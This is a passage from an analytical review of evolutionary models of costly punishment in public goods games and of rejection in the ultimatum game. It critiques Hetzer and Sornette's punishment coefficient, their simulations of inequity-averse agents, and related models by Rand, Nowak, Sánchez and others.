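According to their own equation, however, the median is the best choice only if *k* is already 0.25, so setting *A* to one half assumes the result. When contributions vary, a member does best to contribute the amount that a share 1/(8*k*) of the others exceed. That share is 62.5% if *k* is 0.2 and 25% if *k* is 0.5.

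We can still interpret 0.25 as the value of *k* at which contributions stay constant. When *k* is lower, each member aims below the median and contributions drift down, and when it is higher they drift up. The same justification supports 0.20 in the absolute version, and it has the same weakness, because nothing keeps *k* itself at that value.

Comparing payoffs within the group reduces one difficulty with the absolute version, in which a member saves money by not punishing. In the relative version she has no reason to punish less, because at an efficiency of 3 punishing doesn't change her relative payoff in a group of four.

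The calculation assumes that she competes only with the other three members. If groups keep re-forming within a large population, her contribution hardly affects the average payoff of her competitors. The values in the middle column of the table then fall to almost zero, and the answer returns to 0.20. Hetzer and Sornette describe their agents as strangers who meet once, which suits the absolute version better. But they find it more convincing to interpret one step of the model as roughly a lifetime of dealings within a group. That would justify the local comparison, but it would also mean that strangers in the laboratory punish at a level suited to a different situation.

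Hetzer and Sornette also argue that inequity-averse agents would displace selfish ones. For one such agent among three selfish ones, they calculate an 82% chance of doing better in each period, although their formula gives 80%. Under their formula, the newcomer does better if the probability that it contributes less than the selfish agents is above 20%. Converting that threshold into a chance of success assumes that every value of this probability is equally likely. The result is also odd support for a theory of cooperation, because the newcomer gains by contributing less than the selfish agents.

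### The median in three experiments

To test the prediction, Hetzer and Sornette pooled data from 440 participants in both of Fehr and Gächter's experiments and one by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak, in which some participants learned only after the last round how much others had punished them. All three experiments used groups of four, a multiplier of 1.6 and an efficiency of about 3. For each pair in which one member gave more than the other, Hetzer and Sornette divided what the higher contributor spent on punishing the lower one by the difference in their contributions. The median ratio was 0.25, as predicted.

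| Data | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, earlier experiment | 0.242 to 0.266 |
| Fehr and Gächter, later experiment | 0.249 to 0.334 |
| Fudenberg and Pathak | 0.157 to 0.261 |
| All three | 0.250 to 0.250 |

The first two intervals exclude 0.20, but the third includes both predictions. Hetzer and Sornette also found no significant difference between the ratios from the first round and those from all rounds. This fits their assumption that people bring a fixed *k* to the experiment.

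The pooled interval has zero width. Hetzer and Sornette calculated it by repeatedly resampling their data, so a very large number of pairs must have had a ratio of exactly 0.25. The likely reason is that people contributed and punished in whole units. Spending 1 unit on a shortfall of 4, or 2 on a shortfall of 8, gives 0.25, and the median of such data tends to be one of a few simple fractions.

Rounding can turn a coefficient of 0.20 into a median of 0.25. For example, punishers might aim to spend 0.2 units per unit of shortfall, rounding to the nearest whole unit but always spending at least 1. They would then spend 1 unit on shortfalls of 1 to 7 and 2 units on shortfalls of 8 or 9. If each whole-unit shortfall from 1 to 9 were equally common, the median ratio of spending to shortfall would be exactly 0.25. The real shortfalls were not distributed like this, but the example shows that a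 median of 0.25 does not rule out an underlying coefficient of 0.20.

It also matters whether the median includes pairs in which the higher contributor spent nothing on punishment. Hetzer and Sornette say that they sampled "all realized" punishments, which could mean either. If they counted the zeros, more than half of the shortfalls must have led to punishment, since the median would otherwise be zero. If they left them out, 0.25 describes only the people who punished. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes the same figure as what "most punishers" spend, which suggests that the zeros were left out. They should be counted, because the model treats *k* as a norm that everyone shares, and a member deciding what to contribute has to allow for people who won't punish her.

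The value of *k* is also uncertain because the efficiency of 3 is only a rough figure for Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiment. An efficiency of 2.5 would give a *k* of 0.33, and one of 3.5 would give 0.20.

### Why the earlier paper found 0.2

The data from the third experiment, by Fudenberg and Pathak, cannot explain why the coefficient rose to 0.25 from the slope of about 0.2 that Hetzer and Sornette found in 2009. That experiment has the lowest interval of the three, and the other two each have a median of about 0.25 or more.

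The later version summarises the data differently. The earlier slope describes average spending across all pairs, including those in which nobody punished. If people punished four out of five shortfalls and spent 0.25 per unit each time, the average would be 0.20 but the median would be 0.25.

In 2009, Hetzer and Sornette also averaged the ratios within each group and found that the most common group average was near 0.2. They took twelve ratios from each group of four, one for each member's treatment of each other member. But at most six of these can involve a higher contributor judging a lower one, so the average depends on how one handles the remaining ratios.

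The theory gives a reason to prefer the average to the median. A member who weighs her expected earnings cares about how much punishment to expect, and a few harsh punishers raise that expectation even if most people punish little. Hetzer and Sornette justify the median by saying that people contribute the median of what they expect others to contribute, but this gives no reason to take the median of punishment ratios.

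Using the average does not establish 0.20 either, because in their 2013 simulation paper Hetzer and Sornette describe the slope of a similar line, this time fitted to all three experiments, as close to 0.25. The data are compatible with a coefficient of around 0.2 to 0.25, and the difference between the two versions is smaller than the difference made by the choice of summary.

### An experiment that would separate the versions

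Hetzer and Sornette suggest testing their formula with other group sizes and punishment efficiencies. This would test whether either formula works but do little to tell them apart. Both make *k* proportional to 1/(*r* − 1), so the relative version is 25% higher at every efficiency. In larger groups with the same multiplier, the predictions are closer together, at 0.125 and 0.114 for groups of eight.

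The way to separate them is to vary the multiplier while keeping four members and an efficiency of 3.

| Multiplier (*g*) | Predicted *k*, absolute payoffs | Predicted *k*, relative payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3.2 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

At a multiplier of 3.2, the relative version predicts almost four times as much punishment per unit of shortfall as the absolute version, a difference too large for any plausible rounding to hide. The experiment could also contradict both versions. When a member holds back one unit, every other member loses 0.3 units at a multiplier of 1.2 and 0.8 units at a multiplier of 3.2. If people punish in proportion to the harm they suffer, *k* should rise with the multiplier instead of falling or staying constant.

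A higher multiplier would probably also raise contributions, leaving fewer large shortfalls to observe. Experimenters could instead ask participants in advance how much they would spend to punish each possible shortfall, as Fehr and Fischbacher did in the third-party game. Larger endowments, say 200 units instead of 20, would make rounding unimportant. A fixed price per unit of damage would avoid the uncertainty about efficiency in Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiment.

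## Would evolving selfish agents settle at the calculated level?

Suppose that everyone in a four-person group punishes with the calculated *k* of 0.2, and that contributions range evenly from 0 to 20 units. On average, a member then spends 2 units per game on punishing others and loses 6 to their punishment. If she stops punishing in a one-off game, she keeps the 2 units and gives up nothing. She still loses 6, because the others' punishment depends on what she contributes, not on whether she punishes.

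She therefore does best to lower her own *k* to zero, whatever the others do. The calculated level is not an equilibrium in *k* unless something else rewards punishers, and Darcet and Sornette's calculation includes no such reward.

Their simulation is a better test than the calculation, because each agent in it has its own *k*. Hetzer and Sornette later ran longer simulations with agents that respond to unfairness in different ways.

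### Agents that start as heavy punishers

Darcet and Sornette put *n* agents in a closed world, where they play the public goods game together for 500 periods. Each agent starts with 50 units of wealth, a random contribution between 0 and 20, and a random *k* between 0 and 1. In every period it contributes its fixed amount, punishes according to the linear rule and consumes 3 units.

An agent that loses money in a period raises or lowers its contribution and its *k* by small random amounts, with increases and decreases equally likely. An agent whose wealth falls below its contribution dies, and a new agent with traits close to the averages of the others replaces it. If the agents' total wealth has grown, each consumes half a unit more in the next period, and if it has shrunk, half a unit less.

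Agents lose heavily in the first periods. With an efficiency of 3.5 and four agents, the average agent gains 6 units from the project, spends 5 on punishing, loses 17.5 to punishment and consumes 3, so it loses almost 20 of its 50 units in the first period. The harshest punishers spend the most and the lowest contributors are punished the most, so extreme traits should disappear quickly.

Darcet and Sornette ran the simulation 200 times for each setting and recorded *k* over the last 200 periods. At an efficiency of 3.5, the most common value was very close to the one their formula gives. The formula gives a slightly higher *k* for groups of three than for pairs and lower values for larger groups, and the simulated values followed the same pattern. The table shows the formula's values for a multiplier of 1.6, along with those from the later formula based on relative payoffs. The last column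 shows what a punisher gains or loses per unit spent, relative to the average of the others.

| Group size | *k*, absolute payoffs | *k*, relative payoffs | Punisher's relative gain per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | +2.50 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.27 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.17 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

This is stronger evidence for the absolute-payoff formula than the single match at 0.2 in the laboratory data, because the formula matches the pattern across group sizes. The relative-payoff formula gives a much higher value for pairs, and its values fall steadily as groups grow. The match also suggests that the simulated agents did not punish simply to get ahead of their competitors. If they had, pairs should have punished most, because a punisher gains most relative to competitors in a pair.

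Darcet and Sornette also varied the efficiency of punishment in groups of eight. When efficiency was low, sustaining cooperation would have required many agents with a high *k*, but strong punishers were isolated and died out, and contributions fell almost to zero. When efficiency was high, cooperation was stable because one generous agent with a high *k* could enforce it at a tolerable cost. At intermediate efficiency, average contributions varied greatly between runs.

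The formula fits less well at high efficiency. It assumes that an agent expects half of the others to give no more than it does. In the simulation, this share stayed near one half up to an efficiency of about 4.5 and then rose, so *k* fell less than the formula predicts as efficiency increased.

The agents in Darcet and Sornette's simulation start with an average *k* of 0.5, about three times the calculated value for groups of four. The simulation therefore shows that excessive punishment declines to roughly the calculated level. It does not show whether punishment would rise to that level from zero, although Darcet and Sornette present the simulation as an illustration of how punishment could first evolve.

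### Seven rules for changing behaviour

In Hetzer and Sornette's simulation of March 2013, all agents began with a contribution of zero and a *k* of zero, in groups of four with the usual multiplier of 1.6 and efficiency of 3. The simulation ran for 10 million periods with thousands of separate groups. Agents lived for about 160 periods on average, so each run covered tens of thousands of generations.

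In each period the agents contribute, punish according to the linear rule and consume an amount equal to their group's average earnings, or a tiny minimum if the average is lower. An agent dies when its wealth falls below zero. Its replacement inherits the survivors' average contribution and *k*, weighted toward the wealthier survivors, plus a small random mutation.

Certain triggers can also make an agent change its contribution and its *k* during its life, each by a random amount of up to 0.005 in either direction. Hetzer and Sornette compared seven triggers. Some concern *inequality*, a difference in earnings, and others concern *inequity*, a difference in earnings that contributions do not justify. "The others" in the table means the average of the other three members.

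| Rule | An agent changes when | Resulting *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | it earns less than in the previous period | stays low, below 0.2 |
| Disadvantageous inequity aversion | it gives at least as much as the others but earns less | settles near 0.25 |
| Advantageous inequity aversion | it gives no more than the others but earns more | far above the laboratory data |
| Inequity aversion | either of the two inequities occurs | far above the data |
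| Disadvantageous inequality aversion | it earns less than the others | far above the data |
| Advantageous inequality aversion | it earns more than the others | far above the data |
| Inequality aversion | its earnings differ from the others' by more than a set tolerance | low if the tolerance is wide, ever rising if it is narrow |

Only disadvantageous inequity aversion produced a median *k* that did not differ significantly from the laboratory median. Hetzer and Sornette emphasise that they had no parameter to adjust, but because they tested seven rules, the match is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had chosen one rule in advance.

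A rule determines only when an agent changes. It does not set the direction of the change or make the agent more willing to punish, even though the rules' names suggest feelings. Self-regarding agents punish free riders by the same formula as inequity-averse agents. They also do not calculate which *k* would earn them most, as a selfish player in economic theory would.

### Why *k* stops near 0.25

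When *k* is below 0.125, members who give less than the others earn more. This difference triggers further changes, so an inequity-averse group cannot settle. Hetzer and Sornette observed especially many deaths when *k* was between about 0.125 and 0.2. Agents' earnings consistently covered their consumption only when *k* was above 0.2.

Hetzer and Sornette also ran simulations in which *k* could not change. Contributions collapsed when *k* was below 0.125, rose steeply above it, and levelled off at about 0.25, where total spending on punishment was also lowest. They suggest that agents may have selected this *k* because it sustains full cooperation with the least spending on punishment. These runs show which *k* is best for a group whose members all share it, but not why agents with separate values would arrive at it.

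The starting point may explain part of the result. Agents begin with a *k* of zero, which changes in small random steps until nothing triggers another change. If the triggers mostly cease above 0.2, agents will tend to stop soon after they get there, even if they would do just as well with a *k* of 0.5. Hetzer and Sornette report that agents near 0.25 were wealthier than those with somewhat lower values, so selection probably helped to raise *k*. Starting some populations with a *k* of 1 would show whether selection also lowers it to 0.25.

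The exact level also depends on how the agents change. In Hetzer and Sornette's 2009 simulation, agents with the same kind of inequity aversion most often evolved a *k* of about 0.2. The rules of the game were the same, but inequity led agents to change only their *k*. They changed their contributions only when their earnings did not cover their consumption, and newcomers gave no extra weight to the traits of wealthy survivors. Cooperation took off at a *k* of about 0.2 in this version and 0.125 in the later one.

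Each version matched the laboratory figure that Hetzer and Sornette were using at the time. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the pair reported the most common value in 2009 and the median in 2013. Details unrelated to the payoffs may shift the result by 0.05, so these simulations cannot show whether 0.20 or 0.25 is right.

### Contests between the rules

Hetzer and Sornette also ran simulations in which the rules themselves evolved. Each population had 512 agents in 128 groups of four, and all of them started with the same rule, one of the other six. Disadvantageous inequity aversion then appeared by mutation. Under the published mutation rule, about one newcomer in 800 would have it at first. It came to dominate from all six starting rules.

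Hetzer and Sornette's explanation is that agents with this rule accumulated more wealth, lived longer and changed their behaviour less erratically. The steadier behaviour may account for much of the extra wealth and longer life. Once *k* exceeds one eighth, an agent in an otherwise equal group falls behind whether it gives more or less than the others, so every unnecessary change is a risk. Self-regarding agents react to any fall in their earnings, including falls caused by someone else's change, whereas inequity-averse agents have no reason to react as long as everyone contributes the same amount.

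If inequity-averse agents win because they are steadier, the contests do not show that a sense of fairness is itself an advantage. Adding an eighth rule, under which agents never change during their lives, could test this. Those agents would be even steadier and would have no concern for fairness. If they beat the inequity-averse agents, steadiness would be the better explanation, but if they lost, responding to unfairness would have some value of its own.

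### What rewards punishers in the simulations

In the 2013 simulation, punishing does not reduce an agent's chance of survival, which depends on how its earnings compare with those of its group. Each group of four is a separate population, so an agent competes only with the three others it can punish. Each agent also consumes an amount equal to the group's average earnings, so its wealth grows only if it earns more than that average.

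If an agent spends 1 unit to take 3 from another, the group's average earnings fall by 1. The punisher earns 1 unit less but also consumes 1 unit less, so its wealth does not change. This holds as long as the group's average earnings stay above the minimum consumption.

The objection that an agent could save money by lowering its own *k* therefore fails in this simulation, but only because efficiency equals the number of opponents. Hetzer and Sornette stress that nothing built into the model favours altruistic behaviour. The group size of four and the efficiency of 3 come from the experiments, but together with competition inside the group, they remove the disadvantage that makes altruistic punishment hard to explain. Hetzer and Sornette got the same results with two other selection methods, but both also compare an agent with its own group.

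Punishers can even gain when their targets die, because survivors pass their traits on to the replacement. Suppose three agents contribute 10 units, a fourth contributes 8, and *k* is 0.25. After punishment, the fourth agent earns 2.7 units and the others earn 4.7 each. The average is 4.2, so the fourth agent loses 1.5 units of wealth per period. Since it gives less than the others and still earns enough to cover the minimum, disadvantageous inequity aversion does not prompt it to change. If this continues, it dies and its replacement inherits the traits of the other three, so punishment here works mainly by removing free riders rather than reforming them.

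Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, studied this kind of reward in a separate model with 2,500 agents, who played in groups of four. Each agent had its own contribution level, severity of punishment and threshold below which it punished others. Agents with low scores were more likely to die, and another agent's offspring then filled the empty place. Shimao and Nakamaru point out that under these conditions an agent can benefit from harming others, even when doing so lowers its own score, because it opens up places for its offspring.

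In a mathematical version of Shimao and Nakamaru's model in which agents meet at random, severity always increases when the efficiency of punishment exceeds the number of opponents, which is also the threshold for a gain in relative payoff. Above this threshold, selection pushes severity towards the maximum the model allows, without stopping at an intermediate level. They also cite a proof by Nakamaru and Dieckmann that, under somewhat different assumptions, neither cooperation nor punishment can evolve when agents meet at random.

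Hetzer and Sornette's simulation is on this threshold, with three opponents and an efficiency of 3, which may be why *k* settled at a moderate level. In groups of eight with the same efficiency, their formula gives a *k* of 0.125, but a punisher would lose more than half a unit relative to its opponents' average for each unit spent. If inequity-averse agents still settled near 0.125, the result would no longer depend on punishers losing nothing relative to their opponents.

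Darcet and Sornette's simulation provides some evidence that the formula can fit even when punishing puts an agent at a relative disadvantage. They used an efficiency of 3.5, which creates that disadvantage in any group of five or more, and the formula still fitted. But selection against punishers may have become very weak. When agents contribute similar amounts, they have little reason to punish, so a high *k* barely lowers an agent's payoff. The remaining *k* may then date from the early periods, and 500 periods may be too few for it to disappear.

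### Is self-interest enough?

The two simulations lead to opposite conclusions about selfish agents. Darcet and Sornette's agents respond only to their own losses and end up with the calculated *k*. Darcet and Sornette take this to support the view that self-interested cost-benefit reasoning, carried out by selection, explains how much people punish. Hetzer and Sornette's self-regarding agents continue to punish only weakly, as the paper's mathematical argument also implies.

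Different definitions of selfishness are unlikely to explain the disagreement. In the 2009 version, self-regarding agents changed their *k* when their earnings did not cover their consumption, which is almost the same trigger that Darcet and Sornette used. They still punished only weakly, and their punishment fell to zero when Hetzer and Sornette removed consumption, and with it the pressure to survive, from the model.

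The starting points are a more likely explanation. Darcet and Sornette's agents begin with far too much punishment and Hetzer and Sornette's with none. Selfish agents may keep an existing *k* once contributions have converged and punishing has become rare, but never acquire one if they start without it. The length of the simulations may also matter, since a *k* that looks stable over 500 periods could still decline over millions. Starting Darcet and Sornette's agents at zero could test the first explanation, and running their original simulation for much longer could test the second.

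The simulations have not so far shown that selfish non-punishers would evolve to punish at the calculated level. They better support a narrower claim, that agents who respond to unfair disadvantage can evolve to punish at that level when they compete only within their own small group. This claim assumes a concern for fairness, which the original cost-benefit explanation was supposed to derive from self-interest. Hetzer and Sornette try to explain that concern through the contests between rules, in which inequity aversion spreads because it benefits those who have it. How far this succeeds depends on whether the benefit comes from fairness or from steadiness.

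### What the agents cannot do

In the simulations by Darcet and Sornette and by Hetzer and Sornette, all agents punish in proportion to the difference in contributions, so selection can change the slope of the rule but not its shape. Shimao and Nakamaru let the shape evolve too, ranging from graduated punishment, which becomes heavier as contributions fall, to strict punishment, which is almost equally severe for everyone below a threshold. Strict punishment produced more cooperation when agents lived on a grid and kept meeting the same neighbours, but graduated punishment did better when they met at random.

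Hetzer and Sornette's agents spend their whole lives with the same three others, which is closer to the grid. If they had been able to evolve a different punishment rule, they might have evolved strict punishment, which no single *k* can describe. The linear rule is a reasonable summary of how Western participants punish, but the simulation cannot explain the rule because Hetzer and Sornette built it in.

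The agents also cannot punish anyone who contributed more than they did. Hetzer and Sornette exclude this deliberately and acknowledge that their results may not apply to societies where such punishment is common. But the exclusion affects the evolutionary argument even for societies where such punishment is rare. If agents had a second coefficient *h* for punishing higher contributors, the direct cost of punishing would not keep *h* low either. With relative payoffs, *k* would have to exceed *h* by 0.25 to keep contributions from falling, so if *h* drifted up to 0.1, *k* would have to be 0.35.

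Models without this restriction give less encouraging results. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed every combination of contributing and punishing. Coordinated punishment of free riders could still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited its stability. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* describes a similar model by Rand and Nowak, in which punishment no longer increased cooperation and selection favoured substantial punishment of cooperators. Hetzer and Sornette conclude that evolution "inevitably" favours a sense of fairness, but they tested this only with agents that cannot punish generosity.

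## What do other evolutionary models predict about rejection?

Other theorists have modelled responders directly, whereas Darcet and Sornette's calculation does not show what a responder gains by rejecting a low offer. These models usually give each player an amount she offers as a proposer and a *minimum acceptable offer*, the smallest amount she would accept as a responder. Selection acts on both. The share of responders who reject an offer of 20 is then the share whose minimum is above 20.

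These models differ mainly in whether refusing an offer ever benefits the responder. In some, refusing only costs her money, and errors or chance keep refusals from disappearing. In others, a responder known to refuse low offers receives better ones, or does better relative to her competitors. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt three of the best-known models and compared them with experiments.

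### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, model players who learn from experience, but imperfectly. Mistakes cost proposers more than responders. A responder who rejects 10 units out of 100 loses 10, while a proposer whose offer of 10 is rejected loses 80 if the responder would have accepted 20. Gale and colleagues argue that responders make more mistakes than proposers because people take less care over a decision when little is at stake.

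These mistakes can persist because they lead proposers to make higher offers. Suppose 30% of responders refuse anything below 30 units. A proposer who offers 1 keeps 99 units 70% of the time, or 69.3 on average, while one who offers 30 always keeps 70. Proposers therefore learn to offer 30. Once nearly all of them do, a responder who would refuse a lower offer rarely receives one, so she loses almost nothing and has little reason to become more lenient.

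In the model's simplest version, both roles have the same error rate, δ. The share of responders with a given minimum changes at the rate

(1 − δ) × share × (its payoff − average payoff) + δ × (1/*n* − share),

where *n* is the number of possible minimums. The first part represents learning, through which minimums that earn more than average spread. The second represents errors, through which players switch to a minimum chosen at random. The same equation governs offers. Without errors, almost every population ends with the lowest possible offer and the lowest possible minimum.

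With 50 possible offers and an error rate of 0.05, Akdeniz and van Veelen found three stable outcomes, in which the most common offer was about 15, 17 or 19 units out of 100. Which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. These offers are well above zero but well below the 40 or so units that proposers typically offer in experiments.

### Chance in a small population

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) relies on chance as well as errors. In its simulations, 100 agents all play one another in both roles. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, but when selection is weak, reproduction depends mostly on chance. Occasionally, a newborn agent receives a random offer and a random minimum instead of its parent's.

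If such mutations are very rare, at most two strategies are present at any time, so a strategy succeeds if it earns more than the other one. Suppose that some agents offer 30 and demand at least 30, while others offer 20 and demand at least 20. When the more generous agent makes the offer to a stingier one, the stingier agent accepts 30 and the more generous agent keeps 70. When they swap roles, the more generous agent refuses 20 and both get nothing. Over the two games, the more generous agent earns 70 and the stingier one 30.

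This reasoning also gives the best share *x* of the money for an agent to both offer and demand when it meets a rival whose offer and minimum are random.

- As proposer, it succeeds with probability *x* and then gets 1 − 2*x* more than its rival, which is worth *x*(1 − 2*x*) on average.
- As responder, it avoids all the deals that would give it less than *x*. Its rival would have gained more from these deals than it would, and avoiding them is worth *x*(1 − *x*) on average.

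The total is 2*x* − 3*x*², which is highest when *x* is one third. Rand and colleagues found this strategy to be most common when selection is very weak and mutations are rare.

If mutations are very frequent, all strategies are present at once and an agent does best by maximising its own earnings, which means offering 50 and accepting anything. For cases in between, Rand and colleagues give formulas that depend on *M*, the population size times the mutation rate. When *M* is above 1, the most common strategy offers (1 + *M*)/(4 + 2*M*) and demands 1/(2 + *M*).

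| *M* | Offer | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 38 | 25 |
| 5 | 43 | 14 |
| 10 | 46 | 8 |

In simulations with somewhat stronger selection, many combinations of selection and mutation produced average offers between 30 and 50 and average minimums between 20 and 35. Rand and colleagues report that averages in experiments fall in the same ranges. Very strong selection drove both averages close to zero.

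Rand and colleagues also tested the theory on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. Participants who found it less clear which people around them were successful offered more and demanded more. This lack of clarity corresponds to weak selection in the model, where agents can hardly tell whom to copy. Participants who thought first impressions were unreliable, which the researchers use as a sign of frequent mutation, offered more but did not demand more. Both results agree with the predictions, but they are correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour in one game, and many things could affect both the answers and the behaviour.

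### How much comes from biased mutation?

A random minimum between 0 and 100 averages 50. If a population's minimums are around 10, most mutants will demand more than their parents. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that this pushes minimums up even if selection doesn't favour rejection. The models of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues both have this bias.

Akdeniz and van Veelen removed most of the mutation bias by letting each mutation move an offer or a minimum up or down by at most 10 units. This substantially lowered average offers and minimums in the model of Rand and colleagues. At the two strongest levels of selection for which they varied the mutation rate, the averages stayed below those found in experiments even if every newborn agent mutated. In the model of Gale and colleagues, it took much higher error rates to produce the same offers as before. Akdeniz and van Veelen's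 example of the original version has an error rate of 0.15, and their example of the new version has a rate of 0.75.

Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and described the results as qualitatively similar. This is compatible with the criticism, because sufficiently weak selection can still raise the averages to any level up to 50. The average ends up at 50, the middle of the range, when payoffs do not matter, so reaching 35 by weakening selection is little evidence of what selection favours.

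Models with very weak selection also make other wrong predictions. When mutations are rare as well, nearly everyone in the population has the same minimum acceptable offer at any time, but this shared minimum wanders across the whole range over the generations. In experiments, minimums differ widely between individuals and much less between populations. In the simulations, offers and minimums also change almost independently, so the average minimum is above the average offer nearly half the time. In real populations, offers are related to what responders will accept.

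Rand and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if selection favoured accepting everything, the most common strategy would demand zero, whereas in their simulations it demands more unless selection is strong. However, a strategy here combines an offer and a minimum. A third is the most common minimum among agents who also offer a third, but across all agents, low minimums are more common than high ones, at least when selection is very weak and mutations are rare. A minimum of *q* gains *q*(1 − *q*) against random rivals, as above. But agents with this minimum can only deal with one another if they offer at least *q*, which is true of a share 1 − *q* of all possible offers. The two effects add up to 1 − *q*², which is highest at zero.

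### Few games per generation

Sánchez and Cuesta (2005), in *Altruism may arise from individual selection*, introduce chance in a different way. In their main model, each agent has a single number, which is both the amount it offers and the minimum it accepts. After a set number of games between random pairs, the poorest agent dies and a copy of the richest replaces it. The copy inherits the richest agent's money, and its number goes up by 1, goes down by 1 or stays the same, with equal probability.

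With 1,000 agents and a replacement after every game, only two agents play between one death and the next, so luck largely determines who is rich. The average minimum fluctuated without settling and was about 33 over the whole run. With 10,000 games between replacements, it climbed slowly towards 47. Populations evolved in the same way when everyone at first offered and accepted 1 unit. A second paper, *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* (Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca, 2005), reports averages of around 40.

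Sánchez and Cuesta attribute these results to chance. Suppose everyone offers and accepts 1 unit, and a mutant appears that offers and demands 2. As a responder it earns nothing, because it refuses every offer. But it starts with its rich parent's money and dies only if it becomes the poorest agent. If it happens to be the proposer in its next game, it earns 98 units. It may therefore survive long enough for others like it to appear.

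The more demanding agents no longer need luck once there are a few of them. Suppose that everyone plays everyone else in both roles, and that a share *f* of agents offer and demand 2 while the rest offer and demand 1. Over one game in each role, the more demanding agents average 98 + 2*f* units and the others 100 − 98*f*. The more demanding agents therefore earn more once they exceed 2% of the population, though Sánchez and Cuesta put the threshold at 3%.

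So chance is needed only to get past this small barrier. After that, the demanding agents spread because offers and minimums are tied together: an agent that demands little must also offer little, and its offers are refused. Sánchez and Cuesta acknowledge that tying the two together led to minimums of 50 in earlier work by Karen Page and Martin Nowak, in which luck played almost no role. When Page and Nowak separated them, offers and minimums both fell to almost nothing.

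Sánchez and Cuesta's version in which offers and minimums evolve separately is therefore the better test of chance. Both rose from 1 and kept fluctuating over 100 million games, with offers above minimums most of the time. Chance does sustain rejection in this version, but the model does not settle on a level that one could compare with experiments.

Chance does not generally promote fairness either. Sánchez and colleagues also simulated a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both cooperate but each is safer hunting alone. Cooperation should take over whenever more than half of the agents cooperate at the start, provided they play many games per generation. But with 100 agents and a replacement after every game, it took over only if almost all of them cooperated at the start.

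Eguíluz and Tessone (2018), in *Critical behavior in an evolutionary model of altruistic behavior with social structure*, also tie offers to minimums, but their agents play only with their neighbours in a network. After each round, agents with random numbers replace the lowest earner and its neighbours. When the agents were arranged in a line, those with numbers above 56 disappeared, while in a random network the limit was 88. In a network where a few agents had very many neighbours, all numbers survived and those around 50 were the most common. The pattern of contacts can therefore greatly change the predicted minimums, but this model both ties offers to minimums and has the upward bias of random replacement.

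### Being known to refuse

In the model from *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), refusing low offers can benefit a responder because proposers may learn what that responder has accepted before. This can happen even if the same two people never meet twice.

The analysis begins with a simplified game that has only a high offer and a low one, and three types of player. Selfish players make low offers and accept any offer. Fair players make high offers and refuse low ones. Lenient players make high offers but accept low ones. If the high offer is 40, fair players do at least as well as selfish ones as long as the selfish make up less than 60% of the population, even if players know nothing about one another.

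Where everyone makes high offers, lenient players, who would also accept low ones, earn exactly as much as fair players, so their numbers can grow by chance. Selfish players can then invade, because few people are left to refuse their low offers. Lenient players are thus second-order free riders. But if proposers sometimes find out that a responder is lenient and offer her less, she earns less than a fair player. Where everyone makes high offers, even a tiny chance of discovery is enough to put lenient players at a disadvantage.

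When some proposers always make low offers, refusing those offers pays only if other proposers are likely enough to know which responders would accept them. Suppose that 10% of proposers always offer 20 units. The others offer 40, unless they know that the responder accepts 20, in which case they offer 20 too. A responder who insists on 40 earns 36 units per game on average. A lenient responder would earn 38 if no proposer knew she was lenient, so insisting costs 2 units per game. But a lenient responder loses 20 units whenever one of the other 90% of proposers knows that she accepts 20. Insisting therefore pays if the chance that a proposer knows this is above 2/(0.9 × 20), or about 11%.

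In general, if *L* is the share of proposers who always make the low offer, the chance must exceed

(*L* × low offer) / [(1 − *L*) × (high offer − low offer)].

The table gives this minimum chance for a high offer of 40.

| Proposers who always make the low offer | Low offer is 10 | Low offer is 20 | Low offer is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 25% | 11% | 33% | never pays |
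| 50% | 33% | never pays | never pays |

Refusing a very low offer can benefit the responder even when proposers know little about them, because the responder gives up little and has a lot to lose from a reputation for accepting such offers. Refusing an offer of 30 in the hope of 40 benefits the responder only if such offers are rare or proposers are well informed. This kind of model therefore predicts that people will refuse low offers far more often than moderate ones, as they do in experiments.

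Nowak and colleagues also simulated the full game with 100 players, each of whom played about 50 games in each role per generation. A share of the population heard about every accepted offer. Proposers made their usual offer or, if it was lower, the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted. Occasionally they offered a little less. Without information, offers and the minimums responders would accept ended up close to zero. As the share of informed players rose, both approached 50, with minimums slightly below offers.

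They stop at 50 only because Nowak and colleagues assumed that a player would not demand more as a responder than she would keep as a proposer. They note that, without this restriction, fully informed proposers would end up giving away almost everything. A responder with a known and fixed minimum has in effect made the offer herself, and the proposer can only accept or refuse it.

Akdeniz and van Veelen dropped the restriction and gave proposers a fixed probability of knowing a responder's minimum. As this probability increased, the average minimum rose. Offers to responders whose minimums were unknown rose too, because proposers could not tell which of them would refuse. At probabilities up to 70%, the average offer to these responders stayed above the average minimum. Akdeniz and van Veelen suspect that minimums do not exceed 50 in reality because proposers can commit themselves more easily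 than responders can, but their model does not include this difference.

Akdeniz and van Veelen call the mechanism *commitment*. Each refusal costs the responder money, but being the kind of person who refuses brings better offers. Reputation is one way for others to recognise such a person, and Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which people could partly predict from facial cues who would reject an offer. Tough responders want to be recognised and lenient ones want to hide, so how much proposers can learn should also evolve, but the model treats it as fixed.

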